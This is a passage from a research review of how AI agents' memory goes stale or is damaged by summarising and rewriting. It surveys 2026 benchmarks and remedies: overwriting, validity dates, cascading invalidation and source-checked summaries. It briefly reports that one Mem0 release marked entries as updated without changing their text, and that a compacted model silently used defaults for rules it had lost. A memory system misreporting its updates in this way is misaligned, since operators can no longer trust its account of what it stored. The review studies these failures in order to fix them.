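| Keeps every version, matches names in the question, puts the newest first | 98.9% | 32.7% | 98.3% |
| Overwrites old versions, matches names in the question | 98.9% | 98.3% | 98.3% |

The last two rows are the most informative because, for each of the 468 questions, both systems ranked the same statement first and differed only in the results below it. One system still returned the outdated versions there, which lowered the reader's accuracy by 65.6 points. A second reader, GLM-4.6, lost 29.5 points. When Murshed reversed the order of the results, the newer-first repair went from 22.9 points worse than plain search to 13.9 points better, probably because Qwen2.5-14B tends to follow the statement it reads last.

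Showing the year beside each statement removed almost all of the loss. This was the simplest remedy in the experiment, and it probably worked because nobody could tell which of two undated statements about an athlete's team is current. It requires the store to keep trustworthy dates and pass them to the reader.

A model can answer with an obsolete fact even when the prompt includes the current one and explains how to tell which is newer. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) used FactConsolidation, a task from the benchmark MemoryAgentBench in which a higher-numbered statement replaces any lower-numbered one that conflicts with it. For each of 74 questions, they gave the model the current fact and three unrelated statements, then replaced one of the unrelated statements with the obsolete version of the fact. The prompt explained the numbering both times.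 Accuracy fell from 100% for both models tested to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B. All 50 answers that changed from correct to wrong gave the obsolete value.

These are small models, and the test probably exaggerates the effect for private facts because its "updates" are often false in the real world. One statement correctly names Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, and a later one replaces him with Thomas Kyd. A model that answers "Beaumarchais" may be relying on what it learned in training. No model learned the office's budget limit in training, so this would not happen with that fact. Poikarayil and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest repeating the test with unfamiliar names.

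An agent with enough stale entries in its memory can do worse than an agent with no memory. In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) simulated an agent that has to pick the right tool for each task. Partway through, the right tool changes and the agent isn't told. During this reversal, an agent that kept every past experience succeeded on 21% of tasks, while an agent with no memory succeeded on 31%. In a version with real data files, the figures were 20% and 30%. Rule-based programs, not language models, chose the tools in both versions, so the experiment shows how stale entries mislead an agent that trusts them. A language model might have noticed that the old tool kept failing.

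Zhou and colleagues also derive a condition for when this happens. Let ξ be the chance that a search returns the stale value, η the chance that the agent then follows it, and b the improvement that the still-current entries bring over having no memory. The memory does net harm when

ξ × η > b

If a search returns the stale value 60% of the time and the agent follows it half the time, stale entries lower accuracy by 30 percentage points. The remaining entries have to raise it by more than that for the memory to be worth having.

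### Changes that nobody states

In the experiments so far, the new fact openly replaces the old one. But people often mention a change without connecting it to what they said before. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of such implicit conflicts, which come in two kinds. In a co-referential conflict, both statements concern the same attribute. For example, a user who said she lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland, but never says that she has left Seattle. In a propagated conflict, a change in one attribute undermines another. For example, a user who cycles to work every day breaks his leg and asks how to recover. He doesn't mention cycling, but the assistant should stop planning bicycle commutes for a while.

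The benchmark has 400 scenarios, which language models wrote and human experts reviewed. Chao and colleagues placed each scenario's two relevant conversations among unrelated ones, up to 150,000 tokens in total, and asked three questions about each scenario, 1,200 in all. The first asks directly whether the old belief still holds, such as whether the user still commutes by bicycle. The second assumes the old belief is still true, for example by asking for a maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day", and the model should object. The third is an everyday request, such as a commute plan for the week, where the model has to apply the change without a hint.

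Each pair of figures in the table gives accuracy on co-referential conflicts first and propagated conflicts second. The last six systems are memory frameworks, all running on GPT-4o-mini. CUPMem is a prototype by Chao and colleagues.

| System | Asked directly | False premise | Everyday request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% / 69% | 30% / 14% | 71% / 55% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76% / 42% | 4% / 3.5% | 39% / 23% | 31.3% |
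| GPT-5.4 | 35% / 9% | 2% / 2% | 29% / 17% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30% / 9.5% | 0% / 0% | 11% / 1.5% | 8.7% |
| LightMem | 52.5% / 21.5% | 1% / 0.5% | 23.5% / 7.5% | 17.8% |
| Mem0 | 17% / 3.5% | 1% / 0% | 22% / 6.5% | 8.3% |
| LiCoMemory | 15.5% / 1.5% | 0.5% / 1.5% | 22.5% / 4% | 7.6% |
| Zep | 10% / 3% | 0% / 1% | 19% / 3% | 6.0% |
| A-Mem | 13.5% / 8% | 0% / 0% | 7.5% / 1.5% | 5.1% |
| CUPMem | 91% / 89% | 78% / 75% | 32% / 43% | 68.0% |

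Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best existing model tested, recognised 92% of co-referential conflicts when asked directly but corrected a false premise only 30% of the time. Requests often contain such premises. For example, the colleague who asks for twelve desks may well write "since we have 40,000 to spend". The models tested date from early 2026 or before, and stronger ones have appeared since, so the absolute scores are probably out of date.

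LightMem's search returned the new evidence for 77.5% of the direct questions, but even then 56% of the answers were wrong. When the question contained a false premise, 99% of the answers were wrong even with the new evidence retrieved. Part of the problem starts earlier, when LightMem stores new evidence. It found the corresponding old entry among its three closest matches 60.5% of the time, but classified only 3.3% of those old entries as needing an update, so both versions usually stayed in the store with equal status.

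### Overwriting the old entry

The simplest remedy is to replace the old value when a new one arrives, so that the reader sees only one version and has nothing to reconcile later. In Murshed's main test, overwriting also cut the store from 995 entries to 467.

To overwrite an entry, the system has to recognise that the new statement is about the same fact. Matching exact names put the current version first in 97.2% of Murshed's searches when statements used the same full name, but in only 16.9% when later statements used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard". Many vector stores treat two statements as the same fact when their embeddings are close enough. With that method, the short forms reduced the figure from 85.9% to 51.3%. A fuzzy matcher that compares groups of three letters reached 71.4% on the short forms, and running it on the question as well raised this to 83.1% without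 an extra model call. Matching is harder still in conversations, where people write "the limit" or "what we agreed on Monday".

A system can also make the opposite mistake and overwrite an unrelated fact. Murshed rebuilt the published method ERASE, in which a language model decides whether to keep, rewrite or delete the five stored facts closest to each new statement. With GLM-4.6 as that model, the current version of a fact came first in 95.3% of searches. With the smaller Qwen2.5-14B, the method deleted facts about people the new statement didn't mention, and for 13% of the facts the search no longer returned any version. *MoM* (2026), which compares memory designs, points out that a wrong overwrite can't be undone within the store, and that a genuine disagreement between two sources is stored as a single answer.

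Software can also report an update that it hasn't properly made. In one older release of Mem0, with Qwen2.5-14B deciding on updates, some updates changed an entry's label without changing its text. The top result was current in 91.3% of searches according to the labels but only 57.3% according to the text. The newer release that Murshed tested had no step for updating or deleting old facts. Operators should therefore check the stored text after an update, and again when they upgrade the software.

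### Adding validity dates

Some systems keep both versions of a fact and record when each was valid. Zep and its open-source library Graphiti store memories as a graph and give each fact a start date, then add an end date when something replaces it. The January limit would run from January to June, and the June limit would start in June and have no end date. To answer a question about today, the system looks for the entry without an end date. It can also look up what the limit was in March, which a store that overwrites old facts can't do.

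The dates help only if the search uses them. Graphiti correctly marked the old version as invalid in 157 of 179 cases, but its default search ignored the marks and put the current version first in only 34.7% of searches. When Murshed made it rank valid entries first, this rose to 83.3%, and the reader's accuracy rose from 59.3% to 89.3%. The systems test covered only 150 facts, but the fault is clear, and a user of such a library can test for it with a few questions.

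Using validity dates also means assuming that the newer statement is right. If the manager says 25,000 and the finance director says 30,000 an hour later, the system will treat 30,000 as current, even though the two may still disagree. MoM suggests marking such entries as contested until somebody resolves the conflict.

### Choosing the latest version by rule

A program, rather than a language model, can select the current version of a fact by taking the one with the highest version number or latest date. In *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory*, Reddy and Challaram (2026) had a language model list every retrieved statement that matched the question, along with its number, and then used a line of code to pick the one with the highest number. On FactConsolidation, this raised GPT-4o-mini's average accuracy from 67.2% to 78.0% with the same retrieved statements. With the longest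 histories, accuracy rose from 61% to 82%.

Most of the gain came from making the model list the candidates before answering. When a language model picked the winner from the same kind of list, accuracy was already 76.0%, so using a fixed rule in code added two points. The rule still has the advantage that it takes little compute and gives the same result each time.

*Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?* (2026) gives further evidence that language models fail to use updates they have received. A rule that always takes the last value written answered 642 of 800 FactConsolidation questions correctly. An agent using keyword search and GPT-4o-mini answered only 41.6% of those 642 correctly. For 496 of the 800 questions, the agent's search returned every statement the rule relied on, but the agent still answered only 52.8% of those questions correctly.

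Rules of this kind have trouble in three situations. The first is when revisions arrive out of order. *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (2026) tested a store that keeps one value for each fact. None of the store's answers were stale, compared with 80% for plain keyword search and 38% when a small language model reranked the results by time. But the store keeps whichever revision arrives last, even if it is older. If the assistant imports an archive of January emails in July, the old limit could replace the June one. The rule should therefore compare the dates of the messages rather than when the system stored them.

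Questions that join several facts are also difficult, because any of the facts may have changed. In *Contract Memory Compiler* (2026), keyword search over current facts answered 97.5% of single-fact questions but only 20.75% of questions that needed a chain of facts. Following the links from one current fact to the next raised accuracy on the chained questions to 78.25%. Removing stale entries is therefore not enough to answer many of these questions.

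The latest statement isn't always the right one. *MemTxn* (2026) uses a latest-version rule, but notes that the rule follows the order of events without establishing which value is true. Sometimes no single value is true. An office may prefer the cheap supplier for routine orders and the fast one before a trade fair, and a rule that keeps only the latest preference would be wrong in one of those cases. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) tests conflicts of this sort, which can depend on time, context or source. A detector that looked for opposing words found only 18% of them.

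### Judging conflicts when new information arrives

Implicit conflicts need judgement, because a rule that compares version numbers can't detect that a broken leg affects whether someone rides a bicycle. CUPMem makes this judgement when it writes to memory. A language model extracts possible changes to the user's situation from each new conversation. The system then collects old entries that those changes might affect, including entries about other attributes, such as the user's commute after a move. The model marks each entry as still valid, stale, replaced, or unknown. When answering a later question, the system may rely only on entries marked as valid, and it blocks any premise that depends on a stale one.

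With GPT-4o-mini, CUPMem raised overall accuracy on STALE's questions from 8.7% to 68.0%. The gain was largest on questions with false premises, which the plain model never handled correctly. On everyday requests, CUPMem reached only 32% and 43%, compared with 71% and 55% for Gemini 3.1 Pro without a memory system. Recording that the user has a broken leg evidently doesn't ensure that a weak reader model will plan around it. Chao and colleagues tested their prototype only on their own benchmark, and it relies on a fixed list of life areas that they designed.

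TEPA waits for repeated evidence before it withdraws an entry. It counts the observations that support an entry (s) and those that contradict it (f), and estimates the chance that the entry is valid as

q = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

TEPA withdraws the entry when q falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. This average changes slowly for a well-established entry. After ten confirmations, it would take 25 contradictions to bring q below 0.3. TEPA therefore also withdraws an entry when its recent success rate falls below 0.34, once there are at least three outcomes. During the reversal, TEPA succeeded on 95% of tasks, and most of its errors came in the first few trials after the change. A purchasing assistant shouldn't wait for the manager to repeat herself, though, because a single message from her should count for more than one failed tool call.

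Like overwriting, TEPA depends on recognising which observations concern the same fact. When Zhou and colleagues corrupted 20% of the labels used for this, success fell to 78%. In a separate test with changing user preferences, the full version of TEPA did no better overall than having no memory. It removed the harm of stale preferences but showed no benefit from storing preferences.

*FadeMem* (2026) uses a language model to check whether a new memory contradicts a similar old one, and if so weakens the old one in proportion to the difference in their ages. A correction made minutes after a mistake therefore hardly weakens the mistaken memory.

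Systems can instead resolve conflicts when a question arrives. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) describes a prompt that makes the model, before answering, trace in order every conversational turn that set or changed the relevant values. The model can use the question to determine which old entries matter, whereas a judge in the writing step has to predict this. The model also recomputes values that depend on changed inputs. However, it needs access to the relevant turns and must repeat the work for every question. Settling conflicts once, in the writing step, makes more sense for an assistant that receives few updates and answers many questions.

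### Following the consequences of a change

When a stored fact goes out of date, entries derived from it can go out of date too. Suppose that in February the assistant used the 40,000 limit to work out that the office could afford fifteen desks at 2,600 euros each, saved that as a note, and then wrote a plan to buy twelve. After the June cut, the office can afford only nine. The note about fifteen desks doesn't mention the limit, so replacing the limit leaves the note unchanged, and a search for "desks" will return the note before the budget.

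Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, handle this with cascading invalidation, which follows recorded links from a changed entry to everything that depends on it. Each entry has one of four states. The January limit would become "superseded". The note about fifteen desks, which the limit supports, would become "needs verification", and the plan that used the note would become "historical only". Entries that don't depend on the limit stay "active", even if their wording is similar. The search favors active entries and ranks superseded ones lowest for questions about the present, but favors historical entries for questions about the past. A separate check looks for outdated assumptions in the question.

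On a benchmark of 100 cases and 300 questions, PACMI made 3 errors, and the best competing method, modelled on A-Mem, made 29. Almost all of the difference came from questions with an outdated premise, so the premise check probably explains most of the improvement. Without it, PACMI got half of those questions wrong. Without the cascade, PACMI made 11 errors in total, though the increase could be due to chance (p = 0.057).

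Cascades may still be useful in larger memory stores. Each case in the benchmark had only six old memories, and the reader saw up to five entries, nearly always including the new evidence, so a cascade could add little. In a store with thousands of entries, the reader could easily see the note about fifteen desks without the June message. The greater obstacle is obtaining the links between entries, which Wang and colleagues supplied by hand. An agent would have to record them as it writes, and a missing link leaves the dependent entry active. PACMI also needs up to one extra model call per question for the premise check.

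### Keeping superseded facts or deleting them

The argument for deleting old versions is that they do harm whenever they reach the reader. The strongest evidence is Murshed's comparison of two systems with the same top result. A store that has deleted an old version can't return it by mistake, and it also takes up less space. Marking old versions as outdated protects the reader only if every search takes the mark into account, which Graphiti's default search did not.

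Old facts can be worth keeping because people ask about the past and updates are sometimes wrong. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, a method that rewrote memories in place correctly answered 42% of historical questions, while PACMI correctly answered all of them. If the finance department asks why the assistant approved a large order in March, the answer depends on the limit that applied in March. Some facts also become true again. When the cyclist's leg heals, an assistant that deleted his commuting habits will have to relearn them.

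The two sides can be reconciled, because a system can keep the benefit of having old entries in its store while limiting the harm they do when the reader sees them. TEPA moves withdrawn entries to an archive that ordinary searches don't cover, and can bring them back if new evidence supports them. *LatticeMind* (2026), a shared memory for groups of agents, keeps the losing value under the label "contested" or "superseded". Keeping labelled values is the better default for most agents, provided that someone tests whether the search handles the labels correctly and the reader sees the dates. The label should also separate a value that has expired from one that was never right. For example, 40,000 is the correct answer to a question about March if it was the real limit until June, but not if it was the manager's typo for 30,000.

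## How summarising and rewriting damage memories

A memory can also become wrong even when nothing in the world has changed, because language models often rewrite what an agent has stored. In compaction, a model shortens the stored history to fit a size limit, usually by summarising it. In consolidation, a model turns several experiences into one general fact or lesson, such as "Large orders need two quotes".

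### Three kinds of damage

Suppose the office manager writes in June: "The limit is now 25,000 euros, not counting rent. While the auditors are here, ask me before using a new supplier. I'm still thinking about the chairs." A model condenses this into three entries: "Budget limit: 25,000 euros", "Ask the manager before using a new supplier" and "To do: order chairs".

The budget entry has lost a detail, the exception for rent. The supplier entry has lost its condition, so the assistant will keep asking long after the auditors have left. The entry about chairs is a guess written down as a fact, since the manager hasn't decided to buy any. An assistant that needs to know about rent may notice that this is missing from its notes. But it has no reason to doubt the entries about suppliers and chairs, because both read like complete instructions.

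Repeated rewriting makes all three kinds of damage worse, because the model usually writes each new version from the previous one. If each rewrite keeps 90% of the details, ten successive rewrites keep 0.9^10, or about 35%, whereas ten separate summaries of the original message would each keep 90%. When a rule has lost its condition, the next rewrite can merge it with similar rules into one that covers cases none of them was meant for. Once a guess appears as "To do: order chairs" in a list of real decisions, the model has no way to distinguish it from them.

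### Dropped details

A summary usually keeps the main story, but later questions often depend on details that seemed minor at the time. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (Petrov, Gusak and colleagues, 2026) lists exact values, units, dates, negations and rejected options as examples of such details. Once a summary has replaced its source, later searches cannot recover what the summary left out.

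Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, measured the loss from compression with 2,000 synthetic facts about how strongly drug compounds bind to their targets. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 compress the facts from 111,000 characters to about 3,000, a factor of 36.7, and then asked it for 20 of them. It answered eight correctly and reported the information missing for the other twelve, with no wrong answers. Because this was a single run of 20 questions, the true loss could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 78%, rather than the 60% measured. The result is also weak evidence that wrong answers are rare, since a sample of 20 would contain none about 12% of the time even if one answer in ten were wrong.

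The real loss was probably greater than 60%, because the summary had room for only 1.5 characters per fact. At four characters each, the numbers alone from 40% of the facts would not fit. In a separate test of the same model, Zahn and Chana recorded no correct answers at compression factors of 5, 10 and 20.

Zahn and Chana also tested repeated compaction. They placed 20 project rules in an 88-turn conversation, including a client's veto on a popular caching tool and a limit of seven retries instead of the usual three. They summarised the conversation, added more work, and summarised the result again. The model retained 91% of the rules after one round, 62% after two and 46% after three, averaged over five runs. They report that it gave no warning of the losses and confidently used common defaults in place of the missing rules. A direct question about a missing number exposes the gap, but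 nothing prompts an agent to look for a prohibition it has forgotten. Both tests support Zahn and Chana's own design, Knowledge Objects, which stores each fact as a separate database record, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

### Lessons that get worse with experience

Some agents learn by recording each attempt at a task and having a language model distil the records into general advice, which it revises as more attempts come in. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to this advice over time. To rule out bad experience as the cause of bad advice, they either used tasks that the agent had already solved or supplied correct solutions.

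The lessons helped at first and then became less useful. On ScienceWorld, a text simulation of science experiments, GPT-5.4-mini's score peaked at around step 20 at every memory size and declined until the test ended at step 100. It sometimes fell below the score of the same agent without memory. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the success rate was 0.64 with lessons from 8 examples and 0.20 with lessons from 128, the same as with no memory. Raw records of the attempts remained useful.

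Part of the decline happens because lessons lose the conditions under which they apply. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, some tasks ask the agent to put an object somewhere and others ask it to clean the object first. The more lessons the model distilled from one type of task, the more they misled the agent on the other. In WebShop, one stored procedure made the agent keep clicking "Next" when it should have clicked "Buy Now", and deleting that procedure raised the success rate.

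In ARC-AGI puzzles, the solver infers a rule from example grids. GPT-5.4 solved 19 of these puzzles without a memory. After it repeatedly distilled lessons from their correct solutions, it solved only about 54% of the same 19. Zhang and colleagues write in their abstract that the model fails on 54%, but according to the data in the body of the paper, it still solves roughly that share.

They then repeated the experiment ten times on a wider set of 33 puzzles.

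| GPT-5.4's memory | Average accuracy | Puzzles solved at least once in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 33 |
| Lessons after one pass through the puzzles | 55.1% | 22 |
| Lessons after ten passes | 38.5% | 20 |

All 33 puzzles count as solved without a memory because Zhang and colleagues selected puzzles that the model solved in at least half of its runs without one. This selection also inflates the 58.5% average. It can't explain the fall from 55.1% to 38.5% between the first pass and the tenth, so that fall is better evidence that repeated rewriting does harm.

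The average changed little after one pass, even though the model no longer solved 11 of the puzzles in any run. To reach 55.1% overall, it must have solved the other 22 about 83% of the time. The lessons evidently made it more reliable on some puzzles and unable to solve others, and an operator who watched only the average would miss both changes.

Stronger models show a similar pattern. Zhang and colleagues tested four models on 50 puzzles each. The models worked as coding agents that could inspect, revise and delete their own memories.

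| Model | Without memory | Best score with memory | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Comparing a final score with the best earlier one exaggerates the decline, because the best of several noisy scores is partly luck. Each puzzle is worth two points, so GPT-5.5's initial gain was a single puzzle. But GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each lost 11 puzzles, which is too many to dismiss as luck. Claude Sonnet 5 still scored higher at the end than it had without a memory.

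### Which part of the rewriting does the harm

Zhang and colleagues gave the model the same records in different ways to separate the effect of rewriting from the effect of the experience itself. On ALFWorld, lessons that the model updated batch by batch scored 17 to 38 points lower than lessons it wrote from all the records in one pass. On the 19 puzzles, one-pass lessons averaged 70.0% over ten repeats and batch-by-batch lessons averaged 55.8%. Writing the lessons in one pass therefore reduces the damage, but an agent that keeps working never has all its experience at once.

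In another test, the model updated its memory after every puzzle, under different restrictions on what it could see or change. The scores are for 50 new puzzles after 400 updates. Without memory, GPT-5.4 averaged 38.6%.

| What the model may do at each update | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Add, delete and edit lessons | 43.2% |
| Add lessons, with the old ones visible | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but not edit them | 64.0% |
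| Add lessons, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the raw solutions and write no lessons | 76.6% |

Banning edits while allowing deletions raised accuracy by about 21 points, so editing old lessons caused much of the damage. Hiding the old lessons raised accuracy from 50.0% to 70.0%, probably because mistakes in them had been influencing the new ones. Even then, the lessons scored below the raw solutions, so the model was already losing information when it first distilled a solution. The three restricted versions appear to be single runs, and repeated runs of the unrestricted version varied by about 7 points, so small differences in the table are unreliable. Hiding old lessons is also impractical because the model can't then avoid duplicates. In a test with batches of eight, it produced almost five times as many entries and eventually overflowed the context window.

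Raw records did well on other tasks too. On ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded on 52% of tasks without a memory and 91% with separate logs of past episodes. With three published methods that write lessons, it succeeded on 57% to 75%. The results were closer on AppWorld, a simulation of everyday phone and web apps, where Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 74% with one lesson-writing method and at most 70% with logs.

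Prompt length doesn't explain the decline, since padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens lowered accuracy by less than four points. Optimising the solver's instructions raised accuracy with a damaged memory from 47.9% to 66.3%, but the gain came largely from instructing the model to treat the lessons as tentative hints.

### Guesses written down as facts

Agents also write summaries mid-task, when the record of their work outgrows the context window. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, collected 29 sets of instructions for such summaries from agent software and found that 21 asked for decisions or next steps. Those instructions require the summarising model to plan as well as report. The agent then continues from the summary and can't tell which entries record events and which are the summariser's own ideas.

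Min and Chen examined 667 summaries that OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, wrote using GPT-5.6 Luna. They called an entry supported if its content came from the previous summary or from the environment, meaning the output of the apps and files the agent worked with. Of the entries listing exact identifiers, 3% lacked support, compared with 21% of decisions, 68% of to-do items and 86% of pending user requests. These shares are upper limits, because the model that judged support tended to be too strict.

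They next traced each failed run back to the action that caused it to fail. Of 44 failures, they set aside nine that came from a faulty task. In 29 of the other 35, the agent had been carrying out a specific entry in its summary. Of those 29 entries, 22 had no support in the environment's outputs, three contradicted the outputs, and four were supported. In one case, the user had asked the agent to reply to a friend with film titles "as per their request". The summary turned this into a note to send the film list, and the agent sent every title it had found, including ones the friend hadn't asked for.

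Language models traced the 35 failures, nine of which came from a single scenario. Counting each combination of scenario and failure type once leaves 19 cases, 15 of which followed a summary entry. Tracing failures also doesn't show how often similar entries did no harm. In an accuracy check, 90.6% of unsupported entries and 92.2% of supported ones were correct, so a lack of support is a poor sign that an entry is wrong.

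Only about a fifth of unsupported plans reappeared in the next summary, but the model wrote new ones each time, so every summary contained about four. The share of all entries that were unsupported fell from 29% in the first summary to 13% from the third onwards. Part of that fall comes from how support is defined, because a guess that survives one summary counts as supported in the next.

Min and Chen's remedy, source-judged compaction, checks each summary before the agent sees it. The system splits the summary into entries and searches the environment's outputs for related passages. A separate judge model then estimates the probability that each entry contains information from those outputs or from the previous summary. The system deletes entries that score below 50% and keeps the others unchanged. The table shows the share of tasks the agent solved in all three attempts. OfficeBench is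 a set of tasks with documents, spreadsheets and email.

| Tasks and model | Ordinary summary | Summary after pruning | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna | 64.3% | 73.2% | 78.6% |
| AppWorld, MiniMax-M3 | 55.4% | 62.5% | 73.8% |
| OfficeBench, GPT-5.6 Luna | 68.4% | 73.7% | 75.8% |
| OfficeBench, MiniMax-M3 | 74.7% | 76.8% | 72.6% |

Pruning probably helps, even though most of the deleted entries were correct, because the user's instruction stayed in view throughout. The agent loses little when an accurate restatement of that instruction is deleted, and when a wrong one is deleted it can rely on the original instead. For example, a user asked for a copy of yesterday's habit log "except I did not meditate today". The summary entry described this as leaving out the line about meditation, when the agent should have changed the answer to "no". The agent failed in two of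 three attempts with that entry and succeeded in all three without it.

An assistant that summarises its user's earlier messages doesn't have this protection, and Min and Chen didn't test that case. The judge would have to count the manager's own messages as a source, or it could delete her budget limit. The choice of judge also matters. When the model that wrote the summary judged its own entries, reliability was worse than with no pruning in three of the four settings.

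### What rewriting gains for ordinary questions

Given these risks, rewriting should at least make memories easier to find and use. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (Yuan, Su and Yao, 2026) compares three ways of storing the same conversations: raw three-turn passages, facts extracted in the style of Mem0, and one summary per session. The researchers combined each with three search methods and asked GPT-5-mini 1,540 questions from LoCoMo, a benchmark of ten long conversations. Each search returned five items.

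| What the memory stores | Embedding search | Keyword search | Both, with reranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw passages | 77.9% | 59.2% | 81.1% |
| Extracted facts | 72.2% | 49.4% | 77.3% |
| Session summaries | 70.1% | 62.7% | 73.3% |

Raw passages did best with two of the three search methods and needed no model calls to store. Summaries did best with keyword search, probably because each entry contains more distinct terms. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the search method matters more than the form of storage, which fits their averages. But they put the effect of storage at 3 to 8 points, while in their results the storage forms differ by about 8 points with two search methods and 13 with keyword search. When the writing step drops a detail, they count it as a retrieval failure, so the comparison understates how much of the error comes from writing. However, five raw passages may contain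 more text than five extracted facts, which would favour the raw passages.

*Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later supported the main finding on more benchmarks. The paper's simple memory system searches raw passages and reranks the results. Replacing the passages with extracted facts lowered its score on MemoryAgentBench from 48.3% to 28.7%. The largest losses were on tasks where the model has to learn from worked examples, which extraction breaks into pieces. Adding summaries to the raw passages lowered the score by 5.8 points, mainly on questions about conflicting facts.

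Bao and colleagues also switched off Mem0's updates and deletions, so that it could only add facts. Its accuracy on LoCoMo rose slightly, from 67.4% to 69.4%. Murshed found that overwriting old versions greatly improves answers, but every fact in that test had changed at least once. In the LoCoMo conversations, fewer than 2% of Mem0's decisions altered or removed a stored fact, so updating could help little and risked damaging a good entry.

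A system that extracts facts does better to keep more of them. *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (2026) compares extraction methods and reports that less selective extraction better preserved the context needed for later answers, although most of the differences were small.

### When consolidation is worth the risk

The strongest argument for rewriting is that raw records grow without limit. An agent with little space for its history must leave something out, and summarising can work much better than deleting the oldest text. In Min and Chen's AppWorld tests, GPT-5.6 Luna solved 84.1% of tasks with its full history, 76.8% with summaries and 53.2% with only the most recent text. The space limit was deliberately tight, at about 4,000 tokens. Yuan and colleagues expect the advantage of raw passages to shrink when the reader has less room.

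The other argument is that a general lesson can help with tasks the agent hasn't seen. Experiments by Zhang and colleagues show that this is possible, since GLM 5.2 doubled its score early on before losing the whole improvement. But raw solutions usually helped more than lessons did with new puzzles. Lessons from a narrow set of puzzles sometimes failed on simple variations of the same kind of puzzle. Developers who claim that their lessons transfer should therefore compare them with the raw records on new tasks, and repeat the comparison as the memory grows.

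Consolidation works better when the model sees many similar experiences at once. GPT-5.4 reached 59.0% after 400 puzzles when it updated its lessons in batches of 32, compared with 43.2% when it updated them after every puzzle. Separating the types of task before distilling them also helped. Letting the model choose when to consolidate helped less reliably. Over ten runs, it did better than forced consolidation with batches of one (49.0% against 43.2%) but worse with batches of eight (39.8% against 47.8%). Letting the model choose worked best when it could also keep raw episodes and consult them while solving new puzzles. In that setup, nearly all of the benefit came from the episodes, and the lessons alone were no better than no memory.

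Petrov and colleagues argue that rewriting is worthwhile for facts if a schema defines in advance what the system must record. A schema for budgets might require an amount, a start date and any exceptions. The model then has to look for the rent exception, and software can reject an entry that leaves the field blank. Their system uses a second model to check the extracted values, and marks a value as unknown when the source doesn't give one. In their evaluation it scored 97.1% on a measure that combines precision and recall, compared with 80% to 87% for competing products. They work for xmemory, which makes the system, so these figures need independent confirmation. A schema also protects only the details its designer anticipated. If it had no field for temporary conditions, the system would still record the manager's request during the audit as a permanent rule.

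## Which losses can be undone and which cannot

A system can undo a loss only if the missing information still exists somewhere it can reach. For example, when a rewrite drops the rent exception from the budget entry, the assistant can recover it if somebody kept the manager's original message. The right repair therefore depends more on where the information remains than on how it was lost.

### Where a copy might remain

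| Where the information still exists | What has happened to the rent exception | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| In the memory store, but the search misses it | An entry says that rent doesn't count, but order confirmations outrank it | Search again with different wording, a filter or more results |
| In a raw record | The entry says only "Budget limit: 25,000 euros", but an archive has the June message | Reread the message and correct the entry |
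| Only outside the system | The system has deleted the message, but the manager remembers the exception | Ask her |
| Nowhere | The message is gone, the manager has left and nobody else knew | None, although the office can set a new rule |

Repairs lower in the table take more time and are less reliable. A second search takes a fraction of a second, while a question takes up the manager's time, and she may misremember. Outside sources also tend to describe the present, so the accounts system may show today's limit but not the one that applied in March. For some agents, the present state is what matters. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends that a restarted coding agent trust the current code over any earlier claim about it.

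Information also gets harder to recover with time, as archives expire and people leave or forget. The reader can't tell the four cases apart, because in each it receives five items that don't mention rent. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that the information is gone.

False entries need a different kind of repair, because other entries can be based on them. Suppose a model misreads the June limit as 52,000 euros, and the assistant bases a purchasing plan on that figure. If the system recorded which entries the plan was based on, it can withdraw the plan along with the limit, using the cascading invalidation described earlier.

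Without that provenance, the operator can only discard every derived entry and rebuild them all from raw records. Even this can fail, because if the assistant told a colleague that the limit was 52,000, the conversation log also contains the false figure, and a rebuild could pick it up unless the log shows who said what. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (Colaco and Lahjouji, 2026), a survey of how models and agents compress what they have read, points out that a false lesson can do more harm than a missing one because it biases later retrieval. The survey lists rollback and revocation among the field's open problems.

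### Why a better model cannot restore a lost detail

Chai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *KVMEM*, explain the limit on recovery with two histories that produce the same summary. In one, the manager writes in June that the budget limit is 25,000 euros excluding rent, and in the other she writes that it is 25,000 including rent. Both become "Budget limit: 25,000 euros". A model that sees only this entry can't work out which message she sent, however capable it is, because its input is the same in both cases.

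Colaco and Lahjouji derive a minimum error rate from the same idea. They measure information in bits, where one bit settles a choice between two equally likely options.

1. Let H be the uncertainty about the answer before anyone consults the memory. With 1,024 equally likely answers, H is 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024.
2. Let B be the largest amount of information about the answer that the memory can supply. Processing can rearrange information but can't add to it, so at least H − B bits of uncertainty remain after the model has answered.
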